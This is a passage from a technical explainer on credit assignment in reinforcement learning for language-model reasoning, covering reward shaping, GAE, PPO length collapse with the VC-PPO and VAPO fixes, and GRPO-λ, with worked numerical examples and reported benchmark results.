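Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of step reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other forms can still leave it unchanged in a particular task. For example, if the bonuses in a solution can never total more than 0.5, any correct solution earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0.5, so a policy able to solve every problem still earns the most by solving them all. But if a policy can't solve every problem, the bonuses may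 favor a less accurate strategy. One that succeeds half the time and always collects the full bonus averages 1.0, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and collects no bonus averages 0.9.

### Splitting the outcome reward

A designer can also divide the outcome reward among the steps. Training maximizes the average total reward, so any split that adds up to the outcome reward leaves the objective unchanged. This property is called return equivalence. For example, a correct 4-step solution with an outcome reward of 1 may earn 0.25 at each step or the full 1 at its second step, and some parts of a split may be negative. RUDDER, an older method for delayed rewards, learns such a split from data.

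Shaping by the predicted value produces a split of this kind. In the three-step solution of the previous section, the TD errors of +0.3, −0.6 and +0.8 add up to 0.5, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) use the same identity to learn from outcomes in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. When each action leads to exactly one next state, as in text, a candidate value function implies a reward for every step. They can compare the sum of these rewards with the observed outcome, so they need no separate reward model.

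Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any reference policy can serve as step rewards without changing the best policy. This works because the advantages along a completion add up to its outcome minus the reference policy's chance of success at the start, which is the same for every completion of the prompt. If a learned model only approximates these advantages, the bound on the loss in performance grows with the number of steps and the square root of the model's mean squared error.

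Jia and colleagues also prove that the corresponding values, which measure how good the situation is after a step, can fail as step rewards. For example, suppose every continuation after opening A gets partial credit of 0.6. After opening B, one continuation gets 1 and all others get 0, and the reference policy finds the good one 10% of the time. With values as step rewards, a solution through A earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the best solution through B earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so training favors A. With advantages, A earns (0.6 − v) + 0 and the best solution through B earns (0.1 − v) + 0.9, where v is the value of the prompt, so B earns 0.4 more. Values also cause a problem when solutions differ in length, because they are never negative and their sum grows with the number of steps, much as the fixed bonus does.

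Return equivalence keeps the objective the same, but the update can still be wrong if the reward is divided after the whole solution is known. Many algorithms credit a token only with the rewards from its own step onwards, on the assumption that it could not have affected earlier ones. Suppose a program waits for the outcome R and then assigns R/2 to each of two steps. Step 2 influenced all of R but gets credit for only half of it, so its update is too small. If the shares depend on how the solution continued, the update can also point in the wrong direction. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ABC that divides a response's reward among its tokens using the reward model's attention map. That reward exists only once the response is finished, so ABC preserves the total but violates the assumption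 that a token cannot affect earlier rewards.

### GAE as shaping with a steeper discount

The TD error, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), is the ordinary reward plus a shaping reward with V as the potential. The value of a finished solution is zero, so the terminal condition holds as well. GAE then adds up these shaped rewards, but discounts them by γλ instead of γ. With γ = 1, the shaping part of the sum is

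−V(sₜ) + (1 − λ) [V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + λ²V(sₜ₊₃) + …]

At λ = 1 the second part disappears. At any lower λ the predictions don't fully cancel, and those that remain replace the part of the final reward that the steeper discount removed. Their errors stay in the credit as the bias of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹e derived earlier.

The theorem requires the shaping reward and the return to use the same discount. Using γλV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) as the shaping reward would restore the cancellation, but the update would follow the gradient of a more steeply discounted objective. Under that objective, the final reward would add little to the return at the early tokens of a long solution.

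When λ = 1, the algorithm uses full returns and shaping has little effect. For any potential that ends at zero, the shaped return from step t onwards is R − Φ(sₜ), so shaping only adds a baseline, which can change the noise in the update but not its average. In GRPO with an outcome reward, shaping doesn't change the noise either, because it adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every completion in the group, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

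### Multiplying credit by weights

Some methods leave the reward alone and multiply each token's credit by a weight, so that supposedly important tokens count for more. The shaping theorem doesn't apply to them, because a weight changes the update directly. Let Q(s, a) be the value after token a, b the baseline and w the weight. The average update at text s is

Σₐ π(a | s) w (Q(s, a) − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

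If w depends only on the text before the token, it is the same for every possible next token and can move outside the sum. The baseline still cancels, and a positive weight only changes the size of the update at that point. If the policy has separate parameters for every text, training with such weights still moves toward higher expected reward. A neural network shares its parameters across texts, so the weights also affect which texts the policy improves on when improving on one makes it worse on another. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect among prompts.

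If w depends on the sampled token, the baseline no longer cancels. Take two tokens that each have a probability of 1/2 and a value of 0.5, so the policy has no reason to prefer either. A method gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, and uses the prompt's average success rate, 0.2, as the baseline. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the first token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is +0.5 when the policy samples the first token and −0.5 when it samples the second. The average push on that logit is

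½ × 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.5 − ½ × 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.150 − 0.075 = +0.075

Training makes the first token more likely only because its weight is larger. With the exact baseline of 0.5, this effect is zero. With a baseline of 0.8, it is −0.075, so the same weights make the first token less likely. A single baseline for the whole prompt is too low where a solution is going well and too high where it is going badly, so heavily weighted tokens gain probability in the first case and lose it in the second, whether or not they helped.

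An exact baseline removes this push between equally good tokens, but token-dependent weights can still lower the logit of a token that is better than average. Suppose three tokens with a probability of 1/3 each have advantages of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3, and weights of 1, 4 and 1. The average weighted advantage is (0.1 + 0.8 − 0.3)/3 = 0.2. The first token's weighted advantage is only 0.1, so its logit falls.

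A weight can also depend on what comes after the token. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They stop the model just before the code runs and ask for its answer, then ask again after it has looked at the result. If the early answer was right and the later one is wrong, they assign the blame to the code and what follows it, and none to the reasoning before the code.

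This rule favours some lines of reasoning over others that succeed equally often. Suppose a correct final answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. One line of reasoning always gives the right early answer, but running code then makes it wrong half the time. Another always gives the wrong early answer, and running code corrects it half the time. Both succeed in half of all attempts, but the first gets an average credit of +0.5, because its failures count as 0, while the second gets 0. This bias may be useful, because the first line of reasoning will succeed more often if the model later learns not to run code that makes its answer wrong, and outcomes under the current policy don't reflect that. The trained model averaged 68.1% over 12 benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best of eight comparable agents, though this figure reflects the whole method, not just this rule.

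### Speed, limited training and normalization

A step reward can leave the best policy unchanged without helping the model learn. For example, setting Φ to zero everywhere satisfies the theorem but has no effect. Bahrpeyma cites a result by Wiewiora for tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores one value for every state and action. If the agent chooses actions by comparing these values, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on its behaviour as starting the values at Φ. A good potential therefore starts the learner with useful values, while a misleading one starts it with errors it must correct. Learners given these different potentials can behave very differently if training stops early, even though they have the same best policy.

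Details that make no difference in theory can also matter in deep networks. Müller and Kudenko reported in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked. In a task that ends, such a constant does change the rewards, because the terminal potential has to stay at zero and raising all the others lowers the reward for the last step.

Unsafe step rewards sometimes speed up learning enormously. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, and they note that these functions are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In a task that required finding a key and opening a door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without the extra rewards and 97.6% of the time with reward functions that the language model had revised after short trial runs. In a simpler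 task of crossing a gap in lava, agents already succeeded 64.4% of the time, and reward functions written in a single attempt lowered this to 38.2%. Extra rewards seem to help most when the agent would otherwise rarely succeed.

GRPO's normalization can also undo the guarantee. Normalizing each completion's total reward does no harm, but normalizing individual step rewards subtracts their mean m from every step, which changes the total of a completion with n steps by −nm. For example, a prompt might have a starting value of 0.5, one correct solution of 4 steps, and two wrong ones of 10 and 20 steps. Safe shaping by the value gives them totals of +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The mean over all 34 steps is about −0.015, and subtracting it changes the totals to about +0.56, −0.35 and −0.21, so the longer wrong solution now scores higher than the shorter one. When most step rewards in a group are positive,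 the same subtraction favours shorter solutions.

### Recent methods and the theorem's conditions

TACO also uses the early and late answers as a reward. Each answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the reward for running the code is the late score minus the early one. The total depends on the early answer, which the policy controls, because the sum starts at the code, not at the prompt, and does not return to zero at the end. This is true even though the reward looks like a difference of potentials and Feng and colleagues refer to a potential from earlier work as their "soundness anchor". With equal weights on the outcome and the difference, a solution that is right throughout earns 1 + 0 = 1, while one that is wrong before the code and right after it earns 1 + 2 = 3.

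Feng and colleagues point out that the model cannot raise this reward by writing its answer early, because that raises both scores equally. But it can raise the reward by getting the early answer wrong. Normalization makes this incentive stronger in easy groups. Suppose all four completions in a group end with the right answer, but one had the wrong answer before the code. The outcome advantages are all zero, so only the difference reward has an effect. After normalization, the completion with the wrong early answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, and these advantages also apply to the reasoning before the code. This arithmetic does not show that a trained model learns to exploit the incentive, but the shaping theorem does not rule it out.

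In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training, provided that each step uses the potential as it stood when the agent left one state and as it stood when the agent reached the next. In 2026, Müller and Kudenko applied this extension to a potential learned from a vision-language model's preferences, which they retrain regularly, recomputing the rewards of stored experience each time. Bahrpeyma could not confirm their claim that the extension covers this method. If the program updates only the arrival potentials, the terms no longer cancel. If it updates both, the original theorem applies at that moment, but the learner faces a series of problems with different shaped rewards rather than the single process the extension describes.

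In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from advice and claimed that this would leave the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method could change it. Ordinary PPO training on text avoids the problem of changing potentials because it scores each completion with a single version of the value model. The potentials then cancel within each completion, even if the next batch uses a new version.

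### Whether outcome rewards are enough

Training might not need step rewards that leave the objective unchanged. He et al. prove that the outcome reward alone gives an unbiased update, even if every token has a true reward that nobody can observe. They assume that the reward for the whole response is the sum of these hidden token rewards. Crediting a token with the whole sum includes the rewards of earlier tokens, but those depend only on the text before the token, so their contribution to the update averages to zero, as a baseline's does. On average, the update therefore reflects only the token's effect on its own reward and later ones.

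He and colleagues conclude that PPO, GRPO and similar methods can all model token-level rewards, but they define that ability as having an unbiased update. Their definition does not include variance, which is the main reason for dividing the final reward. They acknowledge that a single response is a rough estimate and propose sampling extra continuations at selected positions. They also treat dividing advantages by their standard deviation as a change in the learning rate. This is correct when the whole batch shares one divisor, but not for GRPO, which uses a separate divisor for each prompt.

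Jia and colleagues compare how many samples each kind of supervision needs. They consider offline learning, where a fixed policy has already produced the data. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, and then passes them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. For n trajectories of H steps, the error in a policy's estimated performance is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) √(C log(|𝓡|/η) / n)

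with probability at least 1 − η. Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and the true one must be among them. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the old policy did. Learning from step rewards depends on the same C, so outcome supervision is no harder in this setting, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

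The proof is difficult because errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel within a trajectory, so the total can be right even when the individual rewards are wrong. Jia and colleagues rely on states that many trajectories pass through. If the total is right for most combinations of a path into such a state and a path out of it, the error cannot vary much among the paths in or among the paths out. In text generation, only one path leads to each state, so the outcomes cannot determine the individual step rewards. This does not harm the objective, because errors that cancel in every completion produce another return-equivalent split.

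Coverage is a greater obstacle. The last state in text generation contains the whole solution, so C becomes a ratio between the probabilities of entire texts, as Jia and colleagues note. If a new policy makes each token of some solution only 1% more likely than the old one did, the ratio is about 145 after 500 tokens and about 10⁹⁹ after 23,000. The bound is then too loose to be useful for either kind of supervision.

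Later results show that the equivalence has limits even with good coverage. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, when each step's true reward lies between 0 and 1, learning from totals needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy. This is a factor of H more than learning from step rewards needs, and their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds even with two actions per state and fully predictable transitions, so the extra factor comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

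The gap can be far larger when success requires every step to be right. For that objective, Ren and Xie prove that a learner that sees only outcomes may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even with good coverage of the individual steps. In the simplest case, where one of two choices is right at each of 20 steps and the data come from random choices, only about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the learner can infer almost nothing from the failures. With a label on every step, it could identify all 20 right choices from a single trajectory. Jia and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the total is a sum of step rewards. Including the whole history in the state makes the outcome such a sum, with zeros everywhere but the last step, but it also raises C to 2ᴴ.

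Hard mathematics problems resemble this case, since one uncorrected mistake often ruins the answer. But a pretrained model does far better than random guessing. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 36% of 20-step problems but only about 0.0035% of 200-step problems. Outcome rewards can work well on the shorter problems but give almost no signal on the longer ones.

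Reasoning models usually train online, on fresh completions from a changing policy, which the offline results don't cover. Chen and colleagues prove that learning from outcomes can also be efficient online, with the number of samples growing as H³. Their general algorithm has to search over value functions and reward functions jointly, which is very different from what PPO or GRPO does. They also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d features, where learning from outcomes alone requires a number of samples exponential in d, while learning from step rewards requires only about d²/ε².

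Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms rather than from missing information in the outcomes. Their theorem is compatible with this view but does not test it, because it does not establish how fast a policy-gradient method learns from a limited number of noisy completions. It also compares outcomes with true step rewards, whereas real training uses step scores from value models, process reward models or sampled continuations, and all of these scores contain errors.

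## PPO's collapse on long solutions

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found that ordinary PPO made a reasoning model worse. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* proposes a repair called VC-PPO. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few dozen examples of the desired format, then trained it with PPO on past AIME problems and other hard math problems. A program gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

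Soon after training began, the solutions became much shorter and accuracy on the test problems fell. The program checked only the final answer and did not reward short solutions over long ones, so the problem had to be in how credit was assigned to the steps. The team had set λ to 0.95 and started the value model from a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. Both choices were carried over from training chatbots on human preferences.

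### Why the policy learned to stop early

A reward model learns to score a response at its last token, and it tends to score text low when it is unfinished. If it serves as a value model, its predictions rise along a solution even when the policy's chance of success stays the same, and every rise is a positive TD error. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by position and found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages. They conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens and therefore wrote less.

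This explanation doesn't show why inflated early advantages would shorten solutions. If every possible next token at a given point in a solution gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels on average, as a baseline does, so it doesn't make solutions shorter on average. The policy stops sooner only if stopping gets more credit than continuing.

Suppose the policy has found an answer and can either stop or keep checking for several hundred tokens. Either way it is right half the time, so with rewards of +1 and −1 the true value is 0. The value model predicts −0.6 because the text is unfinished, and its prediction rises by 0.001 with each further token. With λ = 0.95, the average credits are:

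- stopping: 0 − (−0.6) = +0.6
- going on: 0.001 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = +0.02

Training therefore favours stopping, although both choices are equally good. Even if stopping cut the chance of success to 30%, its average credit would be −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, still ten times the credit for going on. When both choices are equally good, going on would also get +0.6 at λ = 1, because the intermediate predictions cancel. The bias towards stopping requires both a value model that predicts values that are too low for unfinished text and a λ below 1.

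### Why the value model did not recover

PPO keeps training the value model, which could in principle correct its poor start. But λ = 0.95 also determined the value model's targets, and the final reward has less weight in the targets of tokens further from the end. *VAPO* points out that 0.95 to the power of 100 is about 0.006. A hundred tokens before the end, the value model's own predictions therefore make up more than 99% of the target.

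The final result therefore directly corrects only the predictions for the last few dozen tokens. The correction then moves back through the earlier predictions roughly 20 tokens at a time, so it needs about 400 moves to reach the start of an 8,000-token solution. It can spread faster than this because a network shares its parameters across positions, but in the ByteDance runs the solutions collapsed before it reached the start.

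### Two repairs

VC-PPO pretrains the value model before the policy changes. The original policy generates solutions, and the value model learns to predict their final rewards, with λ = 1. The loss first drops quickly, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the predictions moving into the right range. It then declines slowly as the value model learns which tokens help. After pretraining, solution length no longer collapsed.

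The other repair, which they call decoupled GAE, uses separate λ values. The value model keeps λ = 1, so every prediction learns from the full final reward. The policy uses a lower λ to reduce noise in its updates. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the average share of AIME problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) was:

| Method | Policy's λ | AIME pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
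| GRPO | none | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 29.4 |

The best results come from values between 0.95 and 0.99, as the bias-variance trade-off would suggest. An AIME year has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the difference between 41.3 and 41.9 means little. The 12-point gap between 0.99 and 1 is more convincing, although the study reports only one score for each setting.

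Yuan and colleagues also report a score of 29.4 for VC-PPO without separate λ values. This score and two others match the results for a policy λ of 1, so that run apparently used λ = 1 for both networks. It therefore shows the benefit of lowering the policy's λ, but not whether a pretrained value model still needs λ = 1.

AIME accuracy also depended on how long the value model was pretrained. After 100 steps of policy training, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the value model overfits when pretrained for more than 100 steps. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two methods scored almost the same on science questions and programming, which made up little of the training data.

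### Can any value function be used without bias?

Yuan and colleagues claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's update. In their proof, they write the advantage as the λ-return minus V(sₜ) and then drop V(sₜ), which is correct because V(sₜ) is a baseline. But when λ is below 1, the λ-return also includes the value function's predictions for later text, which do not cancel because they depend on the token the policy has just chosen.

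For example, let V be an absurd value function that equals 1 for any unfinished text containing the word "therefore" and 0 for all other text. If the policy first writes "therefore" a thousand tokens before the end, the TD error at that token is +1. All later TD errors are zero except the last, which has almost no weight at λ = 0.95. The word therefore gets a credit of about +1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and training makes it more common. PPO's collapse is also a counterexample, since it came from a bad value function at λ = 0.95.

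The value model can be trained with a different λ from the policy's, because correct value predictions give an unbiased policy update however the model learned them. Full returns (λ = 1) are a sound training target for the value model because their average is the true value.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) similarly claim that value estimates act as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged in expectation. They infer that value models resist reward hacking. Their claim about the objective, too, is guaranteed only at λ = 1.

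### VAPO's length-dependent λ

*VAPO*, which ByteDance published a month after VC-PPO, keeps both repairs but replaces the policy's fixed λ with a length-dependent rule, λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the solution's length in tokens and α is 0.05. For a solution of 8,000 tokens, λ is 1 − 1/400 = 0.9975. It falls to 0.99 at 2,000 tokens and to 0.95, the old fixed value, at 400. At 20 tokens λ is zero, and below that it is negative, so the rule needs a lower limit on λ for very short answers.

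With this α, the horizon is always 5% of the solution's length. The weight of the final TD error at the first token is about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.08 for the α of 0.4 preferred in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. *VAPO*'s setting therefore does not carry the final reward back to the opening tokens, whose credit still depends almost entirely on the value model.

*VAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B without any fine-tuning examples and reached 60% on AIME 2024, against 5% for ordinary PPO and 50% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Removing one change at a time gave these scores:

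| Change removed | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ values | 33 |
| Length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra training to imitate correct solutions | 54 |
| Sixteen solutions per prompt instead of one | 55 |

The changes to the value model and to λ have the largest effects. The run without separate λ values also fills the gap in the earlier study, because *VAPO* attributes that run's low score to the decay of the final reward. The score drops in the table add up to 123 points, but all seven changes together gained only 55. The effects of the changes overlap, so no single drop measures what a change would contribute alone. Three repeats of the full method scored 60 to 61.

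Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, call the length rule an intuitive heuristic and ask whether its form is optimal. They suggest that results may be sensitive to α, and that a value model may forget rare but critical lines of reasoning as the policy changes. They also ask how the value model's errors spread through bootstrapping and how the seven changes interact. The critique contains no proofs or experiments. However, the theory already shows that a formula based on length alone cannot be optimal in general, because the best λ depends on the value model's accuracy and the number of samples. The two preferred values of α also differ eightfold, which suggests that α needs tuning for each system.

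### What later work confirms

Work from 2026 supports pretraining the value model and training it on full returns, but not the claim that these fixes make PPO reliable or clearly better than GRPO.

Pretraining the value model is now common. *Start Classifying* (2026) lists it among the practical refinements of PPO in recent reasoning systems. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, pretrains a value model with a full pass through a set of tasks before its main run. Value models that don't start as reward models can also need pretraining. In *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the value model started as a fine-tuned language model with a new output layer, and its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55 over 800 steps. Explained variance is a common measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant prediction and negative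 for anything worse. However, on a small set of problems that the policy could already solve, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found no benefit from warming up the value model first.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* supports the case for full returns. When the value model learned from targets with λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1, but policy training remained unstable. The targets included the value model's own earlier predictions, so they were easy to match even when those predictions were wrong. Switching to full returns (λ = 1) made the reward more stable and learning faster.

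Full returns also have a weakness, which is that the value model can miss changes in value within a solution. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated true values at 19 points in each of 64 solutions by sampling at least 128 continuations from each point. These values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat. *TPPO* (2026) also shows solutions in which the predicted change has the wrong sign.

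Li, Yan and colleagues trace the flatness partly to the loss. Every token in a solution has the same target R, so the mean squared error splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the mean prediction. The last part penalizes any variation within a solution. In the earlier three-step example, the correct values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.31 when the answer is right, while a flat prediction of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. Averaged over all continuations, the true values still give the lowest loss. But training rarely sees the same long opening twice, so a network may settle for flat predictions.

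The SP³O method applies the loss at only three or four well-separated points in each solution. On seven mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% with SP³O, 37.6% with PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. Applying the loss at three random points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than PPO, so using fewer points does not by itself explain the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SP³O beat PPO by only 2 percentage points. These experiments used λ = 1, where flat value predictions cannot bias the average gradient. Li, Yan and colleagues note that prediction errors can still affect updates from finite batches and change which updates PPO clips.

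Li, Li and colleagues instead attribute PPO's instability to too many policy updates on each batch. They reviewed 74 of their own runs and found that 23 of the 29 with several updates per batch failed, compared with 8 of the 45 with a single update. The runs also differed in their starting policy, length limit and reward, so the comparison was not controlled. They also studied a different kind of failure, counting a run as failed if the policy's choice of tokens became far more or far less random, regardless of what happened to length. Their recipe uses λ = 1, which rules out the bias towards stopping that appeared at ByteDance.

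But policy updates can cause a collapse on their own. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, PPO's training reward collapsed even at λ = 1. Training became stable, with the same four updates per batch, when the clipping rule limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

A value model trained on full returns can still be biased against long answers. Li, Li and colleagues found that, among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, their value model gave longer answers lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43. This bias does little harm when the prediction is only a baseline. But when they replaced the verifier's reward with the value model's final prediction, solutions became 73% shorter within 100 training steps. They then corrected the score for length and used a threshold to convert it to 0 or 1, which kept solution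 length within 13% of its starting value. The resulting policy averaged 41.1% on four tests, close to the 41.8% for PPO with a verifier.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on programming, mathematics and search, giving every method 30 steps of value-model warm-up. PPO, VAPO without its imitation loss, and a third variant each collapsed on at least one task. One cause was how training handled solutions that hit the length limit. If training drops these solutions from the updates of both the policy and the value model, the value model learns the average reward of finished solutions only, and the policy has no direct incentive to finish. In one such run, the share of unfinished solutions approached 100%.

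EasyPPO drops unfinished solutions only from the policy's updates, and gives prompts with highly variable rewards less weight in the value model's loss. It also trains the value model on smaller batches. None of its three runs on the programming task collapsed, while two of the three PPO runs with the same filter for unfinished solutions did. The main comparison used one run per method on each task.

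VC-PPO's lead over GRPO has also shrunk. Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. VC-PPO averaged 50.4% and GRPO 50.2%, although VC-PPO learned faster at first. Larger value models did not help, since errors were similar from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and varied sharply with the random seed. Shan and colleagues then replaced the value model with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its predictions were more accurate and improved with size. The policy's average rose to 51.9%, but each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as in PPO.

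## Eligibility traces without a value model: GRPO-λ and S-trace

GRPO avoids the problems of a value model by not using one, but it gives every token in a solution the same credit. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) tried to vary the credit from token to token with an eligibility trace, which adds almost no overhead. A later method, S-trace, applies the trace only to selected tokens. Both beat GRPO in some tests, but the trace does something quite different here than in PPO.

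### One advantage in place of every TD error

The derivation starts from the backward form of GAE, which passes each TD error back along the trace. GRPO has no predicted values from which to compute TD errors, so Parthasarathi and colleagues replace every one of them with A, the group advantage of the whole solution. The update for one solution becomes

Σₖ A zₖ, with zₖ = gₖ + γλgₖ₋₁ + (γλ)²gₖ₋₂ + …

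where gₖ is again the gradient of the log-probability of token k. Ignoring clipping, a token with m more tokens after it receives a total credit of

A [1 + γλ + (γλ)² + … + (γλ)ᵐ] = A (1 − (γλ)ᵐ⁺¹)/(1 − γλ)

With γλ = 0.99, the last token gets a weight of 1, a token 100 places earlier gets about 64, and tokens much farther from the end get nearly 100.

GAE does the opposite when there is one final reward and every predicted value is zero. Only the last TD error is then nonzero, so the last token gets a weight of 1, a token 100 places earlier gets 0.37, and much earlier tokens get almost nothing. A solution's TD errors add up to its outcome minus the starting value, whereas GRPO-λ counts the whole outcome again at every token. GRPO-λ assigns the same credit as GAE would if the solution received a reward of A at each token and the value model always predicted zero.

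λ also loses its usual meaning as a balance between observed rewards and predictions. GRPO-λ makes no predictions, so it uses the full outcome at every λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary GRPO. In an appendix, Parthasarathi and colleagues write that raising λ reduces variance and increases bias, which is the reverse of the rule for GAE and of their own introduction.

### Variants that favour opposite ends of the solution

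The method described so far is the "trace" variant. The "weight" variant multiplies each token's own loss by the sum of the trace coefficients up to that token, 1 + γλ + (γλ)² and so on, without passing later terms back to earlier tokens. The first token therefore has a weight of 1, and late tokens have the largest weights.

Each variant also comes with two kinds of decay. The standard kind, "recent", gives a token l places back a coefficient of (γλ)ˡ. The other, "both", is meant to make early tokens as important as late ones. If t tokens come before the current one, it uses the larger of (γλ)ˡ and (γλ)ᵗ⁻ˡ. For a solution of 256 tokens, the limit in the experiments with smaller models, γλ = 0.99 gives these weights:

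| Token | GAE, zero predictions | Trace, recent | Weight, recent | Trace, both | Weight, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 92 | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.21 | 79 | 64 | 84 | 80 |
| 156 | 0.37 | 64 | 79 | 64 | 109 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 92 | 1 | 145 |

The "weight" columns leave out another factor in the loss, which is between 1 and 1.27 and rises with the token's probability. With "recent" decay, the two variants assign the same weights in reverse order. With "both", the "trace" variant gives the first token a weight equal to the length of the solution, and the "weight" variant favours late tokens even more than it does with "recent", so neither variant balances early and late tokens.

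Parthasarathi and colleagues found that training rewards depended little on the choice between "trace" and "weight". Their test scores, averaged over two 1.5-billion-parameter models, four training sets and five mathematics tests, come to:

| Variant | End with most credit | λ = 0.98 (%) | λ = 0.99 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, recent | start | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| Weight, recent | end | 30.9 | 35.2 |
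| Trace, both | start | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| Weight, both | end | 35.8 | 36.3 |

GRPO averaged 33.5%, so two of the eight settings scored below it. At λ = 0.99, the original trace and its mirror image scored within half a point of each other. If the gains came from crediting early steps more, the mirror image should have removed them. The gains more likely come from features that the variants share.

GRPO-λ also enlarges the part of the gradient that comes from the reward. Both GRPO and GRPO-λ were trained with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and both used a coefficient of 0.04. At λ = 0.99, the "recent" weights average about 64 over a solution of 256 tokens, so they multiply the reward's part of the gradient by about 64 and leave the penalty unchanged. Optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel a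 factor that applies to the whole gradient, but not one that applies to only part of it. The penalty is therefore effectively much weaker in GRPO-λ than in the GRPO runs it is compared with.

### Whether GRPO's baseline is biased for later tokens

Parthasarathi and colleagues justify GRPO-λ partly by pointing to a supposed fault in GRPO. GRPO's group mean estimates the chance of success from the prompt alone. They call it a biased estimate for every later token, and conclude that GRPO should use GAE to balance bias against variance.

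The group mean misestimates the value of later tokens, but it does not depend on the token sampled next, so the error adds noise but not bias. In the earlier arithmetic example, the policy succeeds 80% of the time after writing "15% of 80 is 12". The mean squared credit at that point is 0.25 with the group mean of 0.5 as the baseline, and 0.16 with the correct baseline of 0.8.

The trace turns this harmless error into a bias, because a token's weight now depends on how much text follows it, and therefore on which token the policy chose. As with other token-dependent weights, the baseline no longer cancels.

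Suppose the policy has found an answer and can either stop or spend another 100 tokens checking it. Either way it is right 80% of the time, and the group mean is 0.5. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average credits at λ = 0.99 are:

- stopping: (0.8 − 0.5) × 1 = +0.3
- going on: (0.8 − 0.5) × 64 = +19

Training favours continuing, although continuing doesn't improve accuracy. If both choices were right only 20% of the time, the credits would be −0.3 and −19, and training would favour stopping. With an exact baseline, all of these average credits would be zero. The trace therefore tends to lengthen solutions that are going better than the prompt's average and shorten those going worse. In a long solution, this affects only the last few hundred tokens, because the weights further back are nearly equal, but in a 256-token solution it affects every token.

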